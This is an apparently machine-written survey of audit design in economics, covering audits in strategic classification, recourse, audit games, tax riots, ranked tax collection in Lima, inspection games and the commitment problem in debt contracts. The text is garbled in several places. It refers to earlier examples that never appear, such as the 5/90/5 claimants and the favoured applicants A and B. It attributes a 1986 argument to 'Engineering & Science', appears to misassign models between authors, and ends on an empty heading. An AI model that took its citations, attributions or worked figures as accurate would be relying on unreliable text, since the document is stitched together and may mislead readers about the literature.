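Many agencies now use machine learning to score applicants. Das and colleagues suggest using AI to flag a limited number of people for human audits instead of letting it approve or refuse benefits. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies whom to audit when a published formula calculates each applicant's score. The formula uses government records, which applicants can't change, and the applicants' own answers, which may be false.

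If the agency never audits, it can keep applicants honest only by ignoring their answers. This could be a serious loss. For example, an agency that houses homeless people may have no other way to learn about an applicant's history of drug use.

First, suppose that everyone who scores above a threshold gets help. Some of these applicants must be telling the truth, because their records alone guarantee a high enough score. Estornell and colleagues call the others *suspicious*, meaning that someone with the same records could have scored below the threshold by answering honestly. They prove that auditing all suspicious applicants at the same rate minimises the gain from lying. All successful lies bring the same benefit, so if the rates differed, applicants would choose the lie least likely to be audited.

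For example, suppose 100 applicants score above the threshold, 60 of them are suspicious, and the agency can carry out 15 audits. Liars who are caught lose the benefit and pay a fine of three times its value. If the agency audits only suspicious applicants, the audit rate is 25% and a liar gains nothing on average. If it spreads the audits over all 100, the rate falls to 15% and a liar gains 40% of the benefit on average.

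Das and colleagues get the same uniform rate in their model when every approved claim pays the same amount. Their rates differ between claims only because the payments or penalties differ.

The rule is simple but can be hard to apply. To find out whether an applicant is suspicious, the agency may have to check every combination of answers that someone with those records could give, and 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations. Estornell and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

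The problem gets harder when there are only *k* benefits and they go to the *k* highest scores. A lie may then fail even without an audit, and the chance depends on the other applicants. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even with four applicants. A simple alternative is to audit all *k* winners at the same rate. With *B* audits and a fine worth *c* times the benefit, the gain from lying is then at most

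1 − (1 + *c*) × *B*/*k*

times the benefit more than under the best plan, and no one gains by lying if this expression is zero or less. An agency with 100 homes and a fine as bad as losing a home would need at most 50 audits. But homeless applicants can't pay such a fine. If they can lose only the home, the agency may have to audit all 100 winners to be sure that no one gains by lying.

It can be even harder to calculate how much an applicant could gain by lying under a given plan. Estornell and colleagues show that, for the worst possible scoring formulas, this can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, even with only two applicants. The calculation is quick if the plan uses a threshold and a common type of formula, such as a linear or logistic one, and the distribution of applicants is simple enough. For other formulas, the agency can often estimate the gain by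 simulating many groups of applicants.

### Lying or really improving

Rejected applicants can sometimes do better next time without lying. Someone whom a bank has refused a credit card could pay off a debt or take a second job, or could merely claim to have done so. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023) adds this choice to the model. (*Recourse* is the term for steps that really improve an applicant's position.)

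Suppose a card is worth 100 to each applicant and the fine for lying is 300. A liar who is caught loses both, so at an audit rate of 15% lying costs 60 on average. Applicants who can qualify honestly for less than 60 will do so, and the rest will lie. At 25%, lying costs 100 on average, which is all the card is worth, so applicants gain nothing by it. Those who can qualify for less than 100 will do so, and the others will give up.

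The paper shows that auditing all approved applicants at the same rate maximises a bank's profit and also maximises the number of people who improve instead of lying. The same policy achieves both because applicants who improve become profitable customers, while those who lie successfully lose the bank money. The bank doesn't need to know how much improvement costs the applicants.

A principal can also spend part of its audit budget on subsidies that lower the cost of improving, such as courses on managing money. If the card is worth the same to everyone, both kinds of principal should choose the same subsidy. In the paper's example, a subsidy of *b* divides the cost of improving by *b* + 1, and the principal should spend nearly half of its budget on subsidies. But this example is very favourable to subsidies, since the first unit of money halves the cost. In general, a subsidy is worthwhile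 only if spending some percentage of the budget on it reduces the cost of improving by at least that percentage.

Applicants pay the most in fines at intermediate audit rates. Suppose that in the credit card example the cost of improving is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. At an audit rate of 5%, 80% of rejected applicants lie, and fines average 12 per rejected applicant. The average rises to almost 19 at a rate of 12.5%, then falls back to 12 at 20% and to zero at 25%. The same pattern appeared in experiments with four datasets on incomes, law students and loans. An agency that judged its auditors by the fines they collected would therefore discourage them from auditing enough to stop the lies.

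### Checking one part of an application

An audit may cover only one of an applicant's claims. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6. Faking a higher income costs 0.3, faking assets costs 0.2, and being caught costs 2. If the lender detects either fake 5% of the time, faking assets has the lowest cost, 0.3 including the expected penalty. If it detects both 40% of the time, each fake costs at least 1, so the applicant earns the credential.

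To deter this applicant, the lender has to detect at least 15% of fake incomes and 20% of fake assets. If it reaches only one of these rates, the applicant will use the other fake. If different applicants can fake different combinations of claims and the lender has a fixed audit budget, it has to decide which combinations to cover. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this problem is NP-hard. An efficient method exists if the lender can buy as many audits as it likes at a fixed price, and if its aim is to deter fakes, with no credit for catching them.

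Their lender also chooses the scoring formula. Without audits, it may have to give little weight to a claim that is easy to fake, even if the claim is very informative about honest applicants. With audits, it can give the claim more weight, but this also makes faking the claim more profitable, so the lender has to choose the formula and the audit rates together.

### Choosing the penalty as well

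Some principals can set their own penalties. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) describe a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can inspect only one of several records, so it chooses the probability of inspecting each. It also chooses a single fine for all violations. High fines reduce productivity even when no one pays them, because they make the workplace fearful.

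Suppose an employee would gain 6 from looking at a celebrity's record and 4 from looking at a neighbour's, but would gain nothing and pay a fine if the hospital inspected that record. If the hospital can inspect only one record, the smallest fine that deters the employee from looking at either is √24, or about 4.9. At that fine, the hospital inspects the celebrity's record 55% of the time and the neighbour's 45% of the time.

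With many records, finding the best fine is harder. Standard methods quickly find the best inspection rates for any given fine. But as the fine rises, the hospital's payoff may rise, fall and rise again, so a search that stops when the payoff starts to fall can miss the best fine. Blocki and colleagues show that, in the best plan, every record the hospital ever inspects is equally tempting. This lets them work through the records in order and get as close as they like to the best plan in a reasonable time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspections.

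These models are more optimistic than Das and colleagues' because they assume that an employee who is indifferent between two violations chooses the one better for the hospital.

Lundy, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Allocation for Social Good*, take the audits as given and design the penalties instead. In their model, a food bank sends shipments to food pantries. Each pantry knows how likely it is to use a shipment and may exaggerate that likelihood to get one. The food bank already has to monitor how pantries use its food, so it always finds out whether a shipment went to waste.

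The food bank could give a shipment to the pantry that reports the highest chance of using it, at a price equal to the second-highest reported chance. This standard auction keeps reports honest, but it takes money from pantries that need it. Lundy and colleagues show that the food bank can instead charge the winner only if the shipment goes unused. Suppose the second-highest chance is one third. The auction price is then one third of the shipment's value, while the new charge is one half. A pantry that is two thirds likely to use the shipment pays one sixth on average. A pantry with only a one-fifth chance would pay two fifths on average for a benefit of one fifth, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If each pantry's chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the new rule halves the average payment.

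Food banks usually can't charge pantries, so Lundy and colleagues turn the charges into a debt that pantries clear by missing later rounds. In their example, a pantry runs up charges of 5, 0 and 3 over three rounds, for a total of 8. Each missed round cancels 4, so the pantry has to miss the next two. The amount cancelled per missed round has to equal a pantry's average gain from taking part in a round. The scheme assumes that the rounds never end, since a pantry about to close would have nothing to lose by running up a debt.

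## Preventing agents from settling on lying together

Suppose 100 people receive a low benefit, and any of them could falsely claim one worth 1,000 more. A liar who is caught loses 4,000, so an audit rate above one quarter makes lying unprofitable. The office can do 10 audits. If only one person lies, the office has a single claim to check and is certain to catch the liar. If all 100 lie, each faces an audit rate of one in ten.

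| Number of liars | Audit rate for each | Average gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −3,000 |
| 20 | 50% | −1,000 |
| 40 | 25% | 0 |
| 60 | 17% | 333 |
| 100 | 10% | 600 |

Everyone being honest is one equilibrium, and everyone lying is another. A claimant who expects at least 40 others to lie does better by lying too. Honest claims for the higher benefit lower this threshold, because the office can't tell them from false ones. If another 20 people are entitled to the higher benefit and claim it, lying is the better choice once there are more than 20 liars.

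Incentive compatibility is no reason to expect people to play the honest equilibrium, and these claimants are all better off in the other one. A cautious designer therefore judges a plan by its worst-case equilibrium. This is more a safety standard than a prediction, since people may well behave better than the worst case.

Meeting the standard sometimes costs almost nothing. An office that could buy as many audits as it needed would announce an audit rate of 26% for every higher claim, however many came in. Lying would then lose money even if everyone did it. The office with 10 audits can't keep that promise, because 100 false claims would require 26 audits.

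### Tax riots

Bassetto and Phelan (2006), in *Tax Riots*, found the same problem in a model of taxes and transfers, where it has a second cause besides the shortage of audits. A government wants to insure many identical households against low income. Only the household knows whether its income is high or low, and the share of low incomes is uncertain. A household with a high income can prove it by showing the money, but one with a low income cannot prove that it isn't hiding more. The government therefore audits only reports of low income, up to a fixed share of all households, and leaves any household caught lying with nothing.

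Taxes and transfers can depend on how many households report a low income. Bassetto and Phelan derive the plan that gives households the highest average welfare among plans where each household does best to be honest when the others are. They prove that, with enough households, this plan always has a second equilibrium, which they call a *tax riot*, where every household reports a low income.

One cause of a riot is that the same audits have to cover more reports. The other is that the best plan redistributes more when more households report a low income. Being strict with low reports in good times harms few poor households and deters many rich ones from lying, so the government deters lying mostly in good times and can be generous in bad times. A household therefore gains more from reporting a low income when it expects many others to do so. Bassetto and Phelan's proof works even if the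 audit rate stays constant, so the second cause is enough to produce a riot. Real governments do something similar when they extend unemployment benefits in a recession.

In their numerical example, household income is either 1.5 or 0.5, the utility of consuming *c* is 2√*c*, and the government can audit 2% of households. If everyone reports a low income, a liar has a 98% chance of avoiding an audit. Even if liars who are caught lose everything, a rich household is willing to pay only about 0.06, or 4% of its income, to avoid that risk. The optimal plan requires a larger payment, so the household lies.

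Bassetto and Phelan compare three remedies. One lets households that report a low income also raise a flag, which is a bet that loses on average if other households are honest and wins if many of them are lying. Once anyone has raised a flag, taxes and transfers for those who haven't no longer depend on their reports, but the audits continue, so lying brings them some risk and no gain. If households expected mass lying, poor ones would raise flags, and rich ones who expected flags would tell the truth, so mass lying cannot be an equilibrium. With this remedy, the government can get as close as it likes to the original optimum, but households must know the economy's parameters and predict one another's behaviour precisely, which few real taxpayers could do.

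A much simpler remedy is to make honesty each household's best choice no matter how many others report a low income. Households then don't need to form beliefs about each other, but the government has to give up most of the insurance it provides. The table shows how much it can still pay in the example if it treats all honest poor households alike.

| Households with low reports | Audit rate for each low report | Transfer that would equalise incomes | Largest transfer that keeps honesty best |
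|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 0.10 | 0.007 |

The government can help generously when few people need it and hardly at all when most do, the reverse of the original plan.

The last remedy is to apply the worst-case standard directly and choose taxes and transfers that make the worst equilibrium as good as possible. Bassetto and Phelan prove that the designer then only has to consider plans under which honesty is best for each household, whatever share of the others lies. The loss from this restriction depends on how much the government knows. Suppose it knows that each of a million households has a 50% chance of a low income. It can use the original plan as long as no more than 50.2% report a low income. If more do, it takes 0.5, a poor household's whole income, from everyone who reported a low income and gives it to those who reported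 a high one. If even 1% of rich households lied, low reports would reach about 50.5%, so mass lying would leave the liars much worse off than honesty would.

If all households are honest, the threshold is crossed by chance about once in 30,000 times, so the threat does almost no harm on average. (Bassetto and Phelan put the chance below one in a million, which would require a threshold of about 50.24%.) But if the government was wrong about the economy and 51% of households were truly poor, it would take everything they had. If the share of low incomes could be anything up to 100%, no such threshold exists, and preventing a riot always requires giving up some insurance. When every share is equally likely, as in the example, the best worst-case plan is no better than the simple remedy in the table.

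### Reacting to the whole pattern of reports

In their model with fixed payments and penalties, Das and colleagues also study *adaptive* plans, in which the principal sets the audit rates only after seeing how many agents made each claim. The principal chooses the pattern of claims it wants and audit rates that make this pattern an equilibrium. It uses those rates only if the claims match the pattern exactly. It responds to any other pattern in a way that gives some agents a reason to change their claims, so only the chosen pattern can be an equilibrium.

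In the earlier example with 5 low types, 90 middle types and 5 high types, the principal did best by letting the low types make the middle claim. It therefore wants to see 95 middle claims and 5 high ones. If it sees the honest pattern of 5, 90 and 5, it audits no one, so everyone would rather make the highest claim. If it sees any other pattern, it audits everyone, so the liars would rather have been honest.

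When the principal pays for each audit, adaptive auditing gains it essentially nothing. In the two-type example, fixed rates can bring the principal's payoff arbitrarily close to 1.875 but cannot reach it. An adaptive plan reaches 1.875 by auditing exactly 25% of high claims when half of the claims are high, and auditing everyone otherwise.

Das and colleagues prove this equivalence on the condition that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms. For any two claims *k* and *l*, with *l* the higher,

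pay(*l*) / pay(*k*) ≥ pen(*l*) / pen(*k*).

A penalty equal to some multiple of the payment plus a fixed sum always meets this condition. When the condition holds and several false claims are equally attractive to liars, a principal that tolerates some lies wants all the liars to make the lowest of those claims, and fixed audit rates can lead them to do so. If penalties rise faster than payments, the principal may do best when liars are spread over several claims, and the proof no longer applies.

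Adaptive plans are more useful when the number of audits is limited. The earlier example had payments of 1, 2 and 3 and penalties of 2, 3 and 4. Of the 100 claimants, 50 were due 1, 30 were due 2 and 20 were due 3, and twenty audits were enough to keep everyone honest. But if all 100 claim 3, the audits cover only 20% of them, and a false claim is worth 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2 on average. Even people who are due 2 would then rather lie, so mass lying is also an equilibrium.

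Das and colleagues show that no plan can remove this equilibrium unless the number of audits exceeds

*n* × (pay(top) − pay(second)) / pen(top),

where *n* is the number of agents and "top" and "second" are the two highest claims. This comes to 25 in the example. With 26 audits, the office can announce that it will use the rates for honest reports if it sees exactly 50, 30 and 20 claims. If it sees too many claims for 3, it will spend all its audits on them. Even if everyone claims 3, a false claim is then worth only 1.96, so people who are due 2 do better to say so. In all other cases the office audits no one, which makes a claim of 3 irresistible and so breaks up that pattern as well. The office carries out 20 audits in equilibrium, but it has to keep capacity for 6 more.

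This plan would be hard to use in practice. It assumes that the principal knows exactly how many people are due each amount and that there are so many agents that chance variation disappears. If 100 claimants came at random from a population with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, honest reports would match the pattern exactly less than 1% of the time, so the office would usually respond to collusion that hadn't happened. It could accept small departures from the pattern, but then a small group could lie without triggering the response. Das and colleagues leave finite numbers of agents to future work.

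The threats are also drastic. In the version with priced audits, the office may have to stop auditing because everyone has been honest, which would be hard to explain to a legislature. An office that can buy more audits has little reason to accept these risks, since fixed rates work nearly as well.

### Auditing in a fixed order

An office that can audit only a few people can instead announce whom it will check first. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) studies this idea for property taxes. The government knows what each person owes, but people don't pay. It can collect by force, for example from bank accounts, but only from a limited number of people. Forced collection therefore takes the place of audits in this setting.

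Suppose 100 taxpayers each owe 100, the government can collect from 10 of them by force, and anyone can settle in advance for 90. If the government picks its 10 targets at random from those who haven't settled, there are again two equilibria. Either everyone settles, because a lone holdout would pay the full 100, or no one does, because refusing then costs only 10 on average.

Now suppose the government numbers the taxpayers and collects in that order. Taxpayers 1 to 10 are certain to lose 100 if they refuse, whatever the others do, so they settle. Taxpayers 11 to 20 can work out that they are next, so they settle too. The argument continues down the list until everyone has settled. In theory, it would be enough if the government could collect from one person, though the argument would then take 100 steps. Taxpayers need to know their own places in the order but not anyone else's.

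Unlike Bassetto and Phelan's simple remedy, this costs the government almost nothing, because it can make the discount for settling as small as it likes. But some people can't pay, and each of them uses up some of the government's capacity to collect. Suppose there are 10,000 taxpayers, the government can collect from 1,000, and 20% can't pay. Among the first 5,000 people threatened, about 1,000 can't pay, and they use up all the capacity. The threat doesn't reach the other 5,000, so they don't pay. The share of taxpayers it reaches is *α*/*q*, where *α* is the share from whom the government can collect and *q* is the share who can't pay.

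Chassang and colleagues prove that with many taxpayers, no other mechanism can raise more. If taxpayers differ, the government should rank them by

(1 − *q*) × *D* / (*q* × *λ*),

where *D* is the debt and *λ* is the capacity it takes to collect it. Someone who owes 300 and has a 10% chance of being unable to pay then comes before someone who owes 1,000 and has a 50% chance, if both take the same effort. This could put smaller debtors under more pressure than larger ones, and the government may prefer a fairer order that raises less.

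They also extend the result to income taxes, where only the taxpayer knows how much they owe. The government names a sum for each person and audits those who refuse to pay it, in order. This is close to Townsend's debt contract. Without fines, the scheme doesn't raise much. If the tax due is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the government can audit 10% of people, the best sum to ask for is 10. Not counting what audits bring in, this collects an average of 9 per person, while the average person owes 50.

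Penalties make an order more effective. In the benefits office example, suppose the list mixes 100 people who might lie with 20 who are entitled to the higher benefit. If the office audits the first 10 higher claims, honest claims will use up its audits by about the 60th person, and everyone after that can lie safely. The office would do better to draw its 10 audits at random from the first 39 higher claims. The first 39 people on the list then face an audit rate of at least 25.6% whatever the others do, which is enough to deter them. Once they are honest, the same argument applies to the people after them, and so on to the end of the list, because only 20 people have a rightful claim.

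A fixed order is vulnerable to collusion. In the example with 100 taxpayers, the first 10 lose only 10 each by refusing to settle. The other 90 would save 90 each by not settling, so they could compensate the first 10 by paying a little over 1 each. Chassang and colleagues think this unlikely among thousands of taxpayers who don't know one another's ranks, but it would be a danger in a small trade or a village.

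### Do people follow the argument?

The person ranked 95th on the list has to believe that 94 others have reasoned correctly, but experiments suggest that people rarely think more than two or three steps ahead. Chassang and colleagues therefore let people settle over time and tell each person their current rank as those ahead of them settle. Someone at the front can see that refusing means certain collection, without predicting anyone's reasoning. The price of settling also has to rise over time, because otherwise people could wait until the last moment and nobody would see their rank change before then.

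They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Players in groups of ten each had 100 points and owed all of them, and the experimenter could collect from one player by force. Players had 45 seconds to settle, at a price that rose from 89 to 91 points. Each player could first settle at a random moment. They played five rounds, of which the last four counted, and 100 points were worth $8.

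| Rule | Players who settled | Points collected by settlement, per player |
|---|---|---|
| Random target | 44% | 40 |
| Fixed order, starting rank only | 51% | 46 |
| Fixed order, rank updated live | 76% | 69 |

A fixed order alone produced a gain of only 7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. With live ranks, the gain was 32 points. The theory of perfectly rational players predicts that everyone will settle under either version of the order, so it does not predict the much larger effect of live ranks. In another experiment, two of the ten players could never settle and the experimenter could collect from two. The share of the other players who settled rose from 47% with random targets to 66% with live ranks. Telling players only how many others had settled raised it to 59%.

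A lower opening price of 80 made players settle sooner but didn't noticeably increase the number who settled. Many players thought ahead, since about half of those who settled with live ranks did so before they were first or second in line.

The results under the random rule fit neither equilibrium. Because more than half of the group refused, a player who refused lost less than 20 points on average, while one who settled lost about 90. Yet 44% settled, perhaps because they disliked the risk, misunderstood the game or felt that they should pay. A designer who assumed the worst case would have been too pessimistic about these players, but assuming the honest equilibrium would have been far too optimistic.

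In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) tested the idea on 13,432 people in a district of Lima who were late paying their property taxes. The district dealt with half of them in its usual way, sending most of them legal warnings and later seizing money from some bank accounts. It ranked the other half and gave those at the top a deadline of about six weeks. As people paid, others moved up the ranking. The district seized money from 533 people in the ranked half and 531 in the other, but collected 9.2% more from the ranked half over five months. Correcting for a few large payments reduces the gain to 7.5%.

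This is good evidence for concentrating threats, but weaker evidence for the chain of reasoning. The ranked taxpayers also got clearer deadlines, and the district usually collects most of what it is owed in the end, so there was no mass refusal to pay that needed stopping. Being in the top group greatly increased the chance that someone would pay, but being in the next group had only a small effect, so most people seem to have waited for their turn.

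Threatening only as many people as an office can act against slows down collection. Suppose an office can act against 20 people every ten days, and people take ten days to pay. If it threatens 20 at a time and all of them pay, it gets 100 payments in fifty days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, it gets 150, and it can still act against the 20 in each group who don't. In Lima, the district threatened about twice as many people as it could act against, and it needed only about half its capacity.

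## When the principal cannot be held to its audit plan

The taxpayers in Lima who paid early did so because they believed the district would otherwise seize their money. Every audit plan relies on such a threat, but once the principal has received honest reports, it would rather save the cost of carrying out the threat.

Engineering & Science (1986) pointed out that the audits look strange under Reinganum and Wilde's cutoff rule. The tax office audits only people with low incomes, who have no reason to lie because they know they will be audited. These audits bring in no extra revenue, but without them richer taxpayers would start reporting low incomes.

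Lenders are also tempted to skip the audit. Suppose a borrower that owes 60 has earned only 20, reports this truthfully and pays the 20. An audit would cost the lender 10 and recover nothing more, so the lender would rather not audit. But if borrowers expect this, one that has earned 100 will also report 20 and pay only that. Villamil calls the debt contract inefficient after the fact, because both sides would gain by changing it once the borrower knows its income.

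A promise to audit at random is no easier to keep. In the example with wealth of 20 or 100, the principal promises to audit half of the reports of 20, even though all of them are true. Rebates make such promises even harder to keep. In the three-level example, each time the principal audits a report of 60, it pays 10 for the audit and then has to return 52.4.

A funder with a favoured applicant is tempted to depart from its audit plan in two cases. When B claims 0.7, the funder could believe the claim and save 0.08 by skipping the audit. And when A reports 0.1 and B reports 0.35, the rule gives A the prize, although the funder knows that B's project is better. If applicants expect the funder to give in, they will all exaggerate. In one equilibrium, the funder ignores the reports, audits one applicant, and audits the other only if the first project turns out to be worth between 0.4 and 0.6.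 The funder then gets about 0.549 on average, compared with 0.608 under commitment and 0.5 without audits.

### The inspection game

The simplest model is the *inspection game*, in which neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. Suppose the agent gains 1 and the principal loses 1 if a lie goes undetected, while the agent loses 3 if an audit exposes the lie. An audit costs the principal 1. If it exposes a lie, the principal avoids the loss of 1 and collects a fine of 3, for a total benefit of 4.

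If the principal never audited, everyone would lie, and an audit costing 1 would bring in 4. If it always audited, no one would lie, and the audits would be a waste. In the only equilibrium, agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the principal is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. Agents are indifferent when the principal audits a quarter of the reports, because a liar then gains 1 three quarters of the time and loses 3 the rest of the time. The principal is indifferent when a quarter of the reports are false, because an audit then brings in 1 on average, which equals its cost.

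A principal that can commit to an audit plan stops the lying by auditing slightly more than a quarter of the reports. Without commitment, the audit rate is almost the same, but some people still lie, because if everyone were honest, the principal would have no reason to audit anyone.

In this equilibrium, the agent's payoffs determine the audit rate and the principal's payoffs determine how many people lie. Suppose a new law adds a prison term that raises a liar's loss from 3 to 7 but brings the principal nothing. The audit rate falls to one eighth, and a quarter of the reports are still lies. If the law instead raises the fine to 7 and the principal keeps it, the audit rate and the share of reports that are lies both fall to one eighth. Halving the cost of an audit halves the number of lies and leaves the audit rate unchanged.

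Commitment doesn't save the principal any money in this example. The principal spends about 0.25 per report on audits either way. It loses nothing to lies if it can commit, and if it can't, the fines it collects exactly cover its losses from undetected lies. Commitment is worth more when lies do harm that a fine can't repair, such as when an unsafe factory gets a permit.

### Taxpayers who lie just often enough

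Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde apply this reasoning to income tax in *The Tax Compliance Game*. In *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim (2009) sets out a simpler version with two income levels.

In the example with wealth of 20 or 100, honest rich agents pay 60, exposed liars lose everything, and an audit costs 10. Without commitment, the principal still audits half of the low reports, because that rate makes rich agents indifferent between lying and telling the truth. An audit recovers 80 from a liar, so the principal is willing to audit only if at least an eighth of the low reports are false. With equal numbers of rich and poor agents, one rich agent in seven therefore lies. The principal's net revenue falls only slightly, from 37.5 per agent to about 37.1, because audits cost little compared with what they recover from liars.

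According to Yim, the original model also includes taxpayers who are honest out of habit. Having more of them does not necessarily reduce the number of lies. Suppose a campaign persuades half of the rich agents never to lie. An eighth of the low reports must still be false in equilibrium, so the other rich agents lie twice as often and the total number of lies stays the same. Lies become rarer only if fewer than one rich agent in seven is willing to lie, and in that case the principal stops auditing.

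Reinganum and Wilde analysed tax audits both with and without commitment. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), the tax office can commit, taxes and fines are fixed sums, and an audit cutoff is the cheapest way to make everyone report honestly. In their 1986 model, the tax office can't commit to an audit plan. Its audits must be worthwhile given what taxpayers report, and taxpayers must report what is best for them given the audits.

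Suppose income can take any value in a wide range, the tax rate is 30%, the fine equals the evaded tax, and an audit costs 300. The office then recovers 60% of any hidden income it finds, so an audit pays for itself only if the taxpayer has hidden at least 500. In one equilibrium, every taxpayer hides exactly 500. The office can work out everyone's true income by adding 500 to the report, but it can collect the missing tax only through an audit, which only covers its cost. It audits nearly half of the lowest reports and none of the highest.

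A principal that can also choose the terms of the deal may change them to give itself a reason to audit. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal that orders goods from a supplier whose costs only the supplier knows. This principal audits more often than one that can commit to an audit plan. It also orders more from a supplier who reports high costs than it would if it could see the costs for free.

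The order is probably larger because this increases the amount an audit can recover. Suppose the supplier's cost is either 6 or 10 per unit, an audit costs 100, and a supplier who falsely claims the higher cost must repay the overcharge plus a fine of 400. On an order of 100 units, the supplier gains 400 by lying and an audit recovers 800, so the buyer is willing to audit if at least 12.5% of high claims are false. On an order of 120 units, an audit recovers 880, so the threshold falls to 11.4%. The audit rate needed to deter lying rises from 50% to about 55%. A buyer who could commit to an audit plan would have a reason to order less, since the supplier would gain less by lying and fewer audits would be needed.

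### Why debt survives

Limited commitment helps explain the loan contracts that people actually sign. Krasa and Villamil (2000), in *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement Is a Decision Variable*, found that random contracts are best when the parties can commit fully, but simple debt is best when commitment is limited, even if the lender may audit at random. This answers the objection that debt is optimal only in models that rule out random audits.

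In the model, as Villamil (2005) explains in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, the borrower sees its income and decides how much, if anything, to pay voluntarily. The lender sees the payment but not the income, and then decides whether to pay for a court to enforce the rest. Before the lender decides, the two can renegotiate. The borrower might offer more money to stay out of court, which would save both of them the cost of going there.

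Debt can work even when the lender cannot commit to enforcement, because a default reveals little about the borrower's income. In the earlier loan example, income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the borrower owes 60 and enforcement costs the lender 10. Borrowers who can pay 60 do so, and the rest pay nothing, so the lender knows only that a defaulting borrower earned less than 60. It expects to recover 30 in court, or 20 after costs, so it goes to court after every default instead of at random. If defaulting borrowers reported their actual incomes, the lender would not spend 10 to collect 5 from one who had earned 5, and every borrower would then claim to have earned 5.

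A lender has reason to suspect that a borrower who offers to settle out of court could pay more. Suppose a borrower who earned 50 offers to pay 45. If only borrowers who earned less than 60 made such offers, those offering 45 would have an average income of 52.5. The lender would expect 42.5 from going to court, so it would accept. But borrowers who could pay the full 60 would then offer 45 too. Including them raises the average income to 72.5, and the lender does better in court.

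Krasa and Villamil's result requires the court to be slightly imperfect, so that a defaulting borrower keeps a little after paying its own costs. The lender's average recovery in court, after costs, must also exceed the lowest income a borrower could have. Both conditions seem easy to meet, though the model assumes that all parties are risk-neutral.

Lacker (1989), in *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, allowed for risk-averse borrowers and reached a weaker conclusion. Debt is best if, for each payment, the lender must either always or never go to court, but Lacker could not rule out that going to court at random would be better.

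Lacker also found that rewards for honest borrowers, like Border and Sobel's rebates, depend on commitment. A lender that is free to choose whether to audit will not pay for an audit that would lead it to give the borrower money. If the borrower's payment reveals its income, the borrower must bear at least the full cost of an audit, and exactly that cost if the lender audits at random, so being audited leaves honest borrowers worse off.

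Costly enforcement limits what a borrower can credibly promise, even if the lender sees the income for free. Suppose a borrower has 100 and enforcement costs 10. If the contract demands 95, the borrower can pay 90.01 and keep 9.99. The lender would not sue, because enforcement would cost more than the borrower has left and the lender would have to pay the difference. The most the borrower can credibly promise is therefore 90.

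### When applicants bring their own proof

A funder needs commitment less if applicants can prove their own claims. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, consider a principal who can't audit and agents who may hold documents about their types. For a broad class of decisions, including awarding a single prize, the principal does as well without commitment as with it.

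Suppose two applicants have projects worth anything from 0 to 1, and each has a 50% chance of holding documents that prove the project's value. Applicants show their documents only if it helps them, so those who show nothing have either no documents or a weak project. Their projects are worth about 0.414 on average, so an applicant who can prove a higher value does so. The funder gives the prize to the applicant with the highest proven value above 0.414. If neither applicant proves such a value, it can give the prize to a favoured applicant. At every point, this is also what the funder wants to do given what it knows.

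A binding promise wouldn't help the funder. It would like to give the prize more often to good applicants who have no documents, but those applicants can't prove they are good. It would also like to identify the weak applicants who are hiding their documents so that it can give them the prize less often, but they would come forward only if doing so raised their chance of winning.

The rule resembles the favoured-agent rule for audits, and Ben-Porath and colleagues show how to compute the best audit rule from a model with evidence. They subtract the audit cost from each type's value and treat every type except the weakest as holding proof. For the weakest type, they also add the audit cost divided by that type's probability. If a project is equally likely to be worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and an audit costs 0.08, the weakest type's value becomes 0.2 − 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.36, which is also the threshold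 in the favoured-agent rule.

They warn that the result about commitment need not carry over to audits, and the bonus helps to explain why. Letting weak applicants win now and then makes them less inclined to lie, so the funder can audit everyone else less. But once the reports have arrived, giving the prize to the weakest type no longer saves any audits and brings in only 0.2, so the funder would rather break its promise. This problem doesn't arise with evidence, because reading documents costs the funder nothing and an applicant who shows nothing really is worth 0.414 on average.

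### Promising a budget instead of a rate

Outsiders can't easily see whether a tax office audits at the promised rate, but they can see its budget. Yim asks how large that budget must be to support a given audit rate when the number of suspicious reports varies by chance.

In the two-wealth example with 100 taxpayers, the principal needs to audit half of the low reports and expects about 57. If it tosses a coin for each low report, it might have to audit all 100 taxpayers, so it needs money for 100 audits. If it always audits exactly half of the low reports, it needs money for 50. Yim's alternative is to audit every low report up to a fixed maximum number of audits. A maximum of 29 is enough here, because a taxpayer who files a low report then faces an average audit rate of about 51%. With many taxpayers, no other plan can support the same rate on a noticeably smaller budget.

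A budget also makes audits more credible if the office can't spend the money on anything else. An office that has already paid its auditors for the year saves nothing by leaving them idle, so even a small chance of finding a lie is reason enough to audit. Real budgets are a little less rigid. Yim reports that $80.6 million of the $9,998 million approved for the American tax office in 2005 went unspent and was later cancelled.

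The principal can also hand the audit decision to an auditor whose pay depends on carrying out audits, but then the auditor has to be honest too. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) shows that an auditor whom agents can easily win over may be useless, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make such audits worthwhile.

*Mediated audits* proposes that the agent report to a mediator, who picks a contract partly at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report. Agents of different types can end up with the same contract, so the principal can still learn something from an audit. This can work better than letting agents choose from a menu of contracts, but the mediator has to keep the reports secret.

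An office that audits every year also has its reputation to protect. If it skipped this year's audits, taxpayers might find out and lie next year. Lacker mentions reputation as a reason people keep promises, but points out that it doesn't help in one-time dealings, which include many loans.

### Pretending to be a capable auditor

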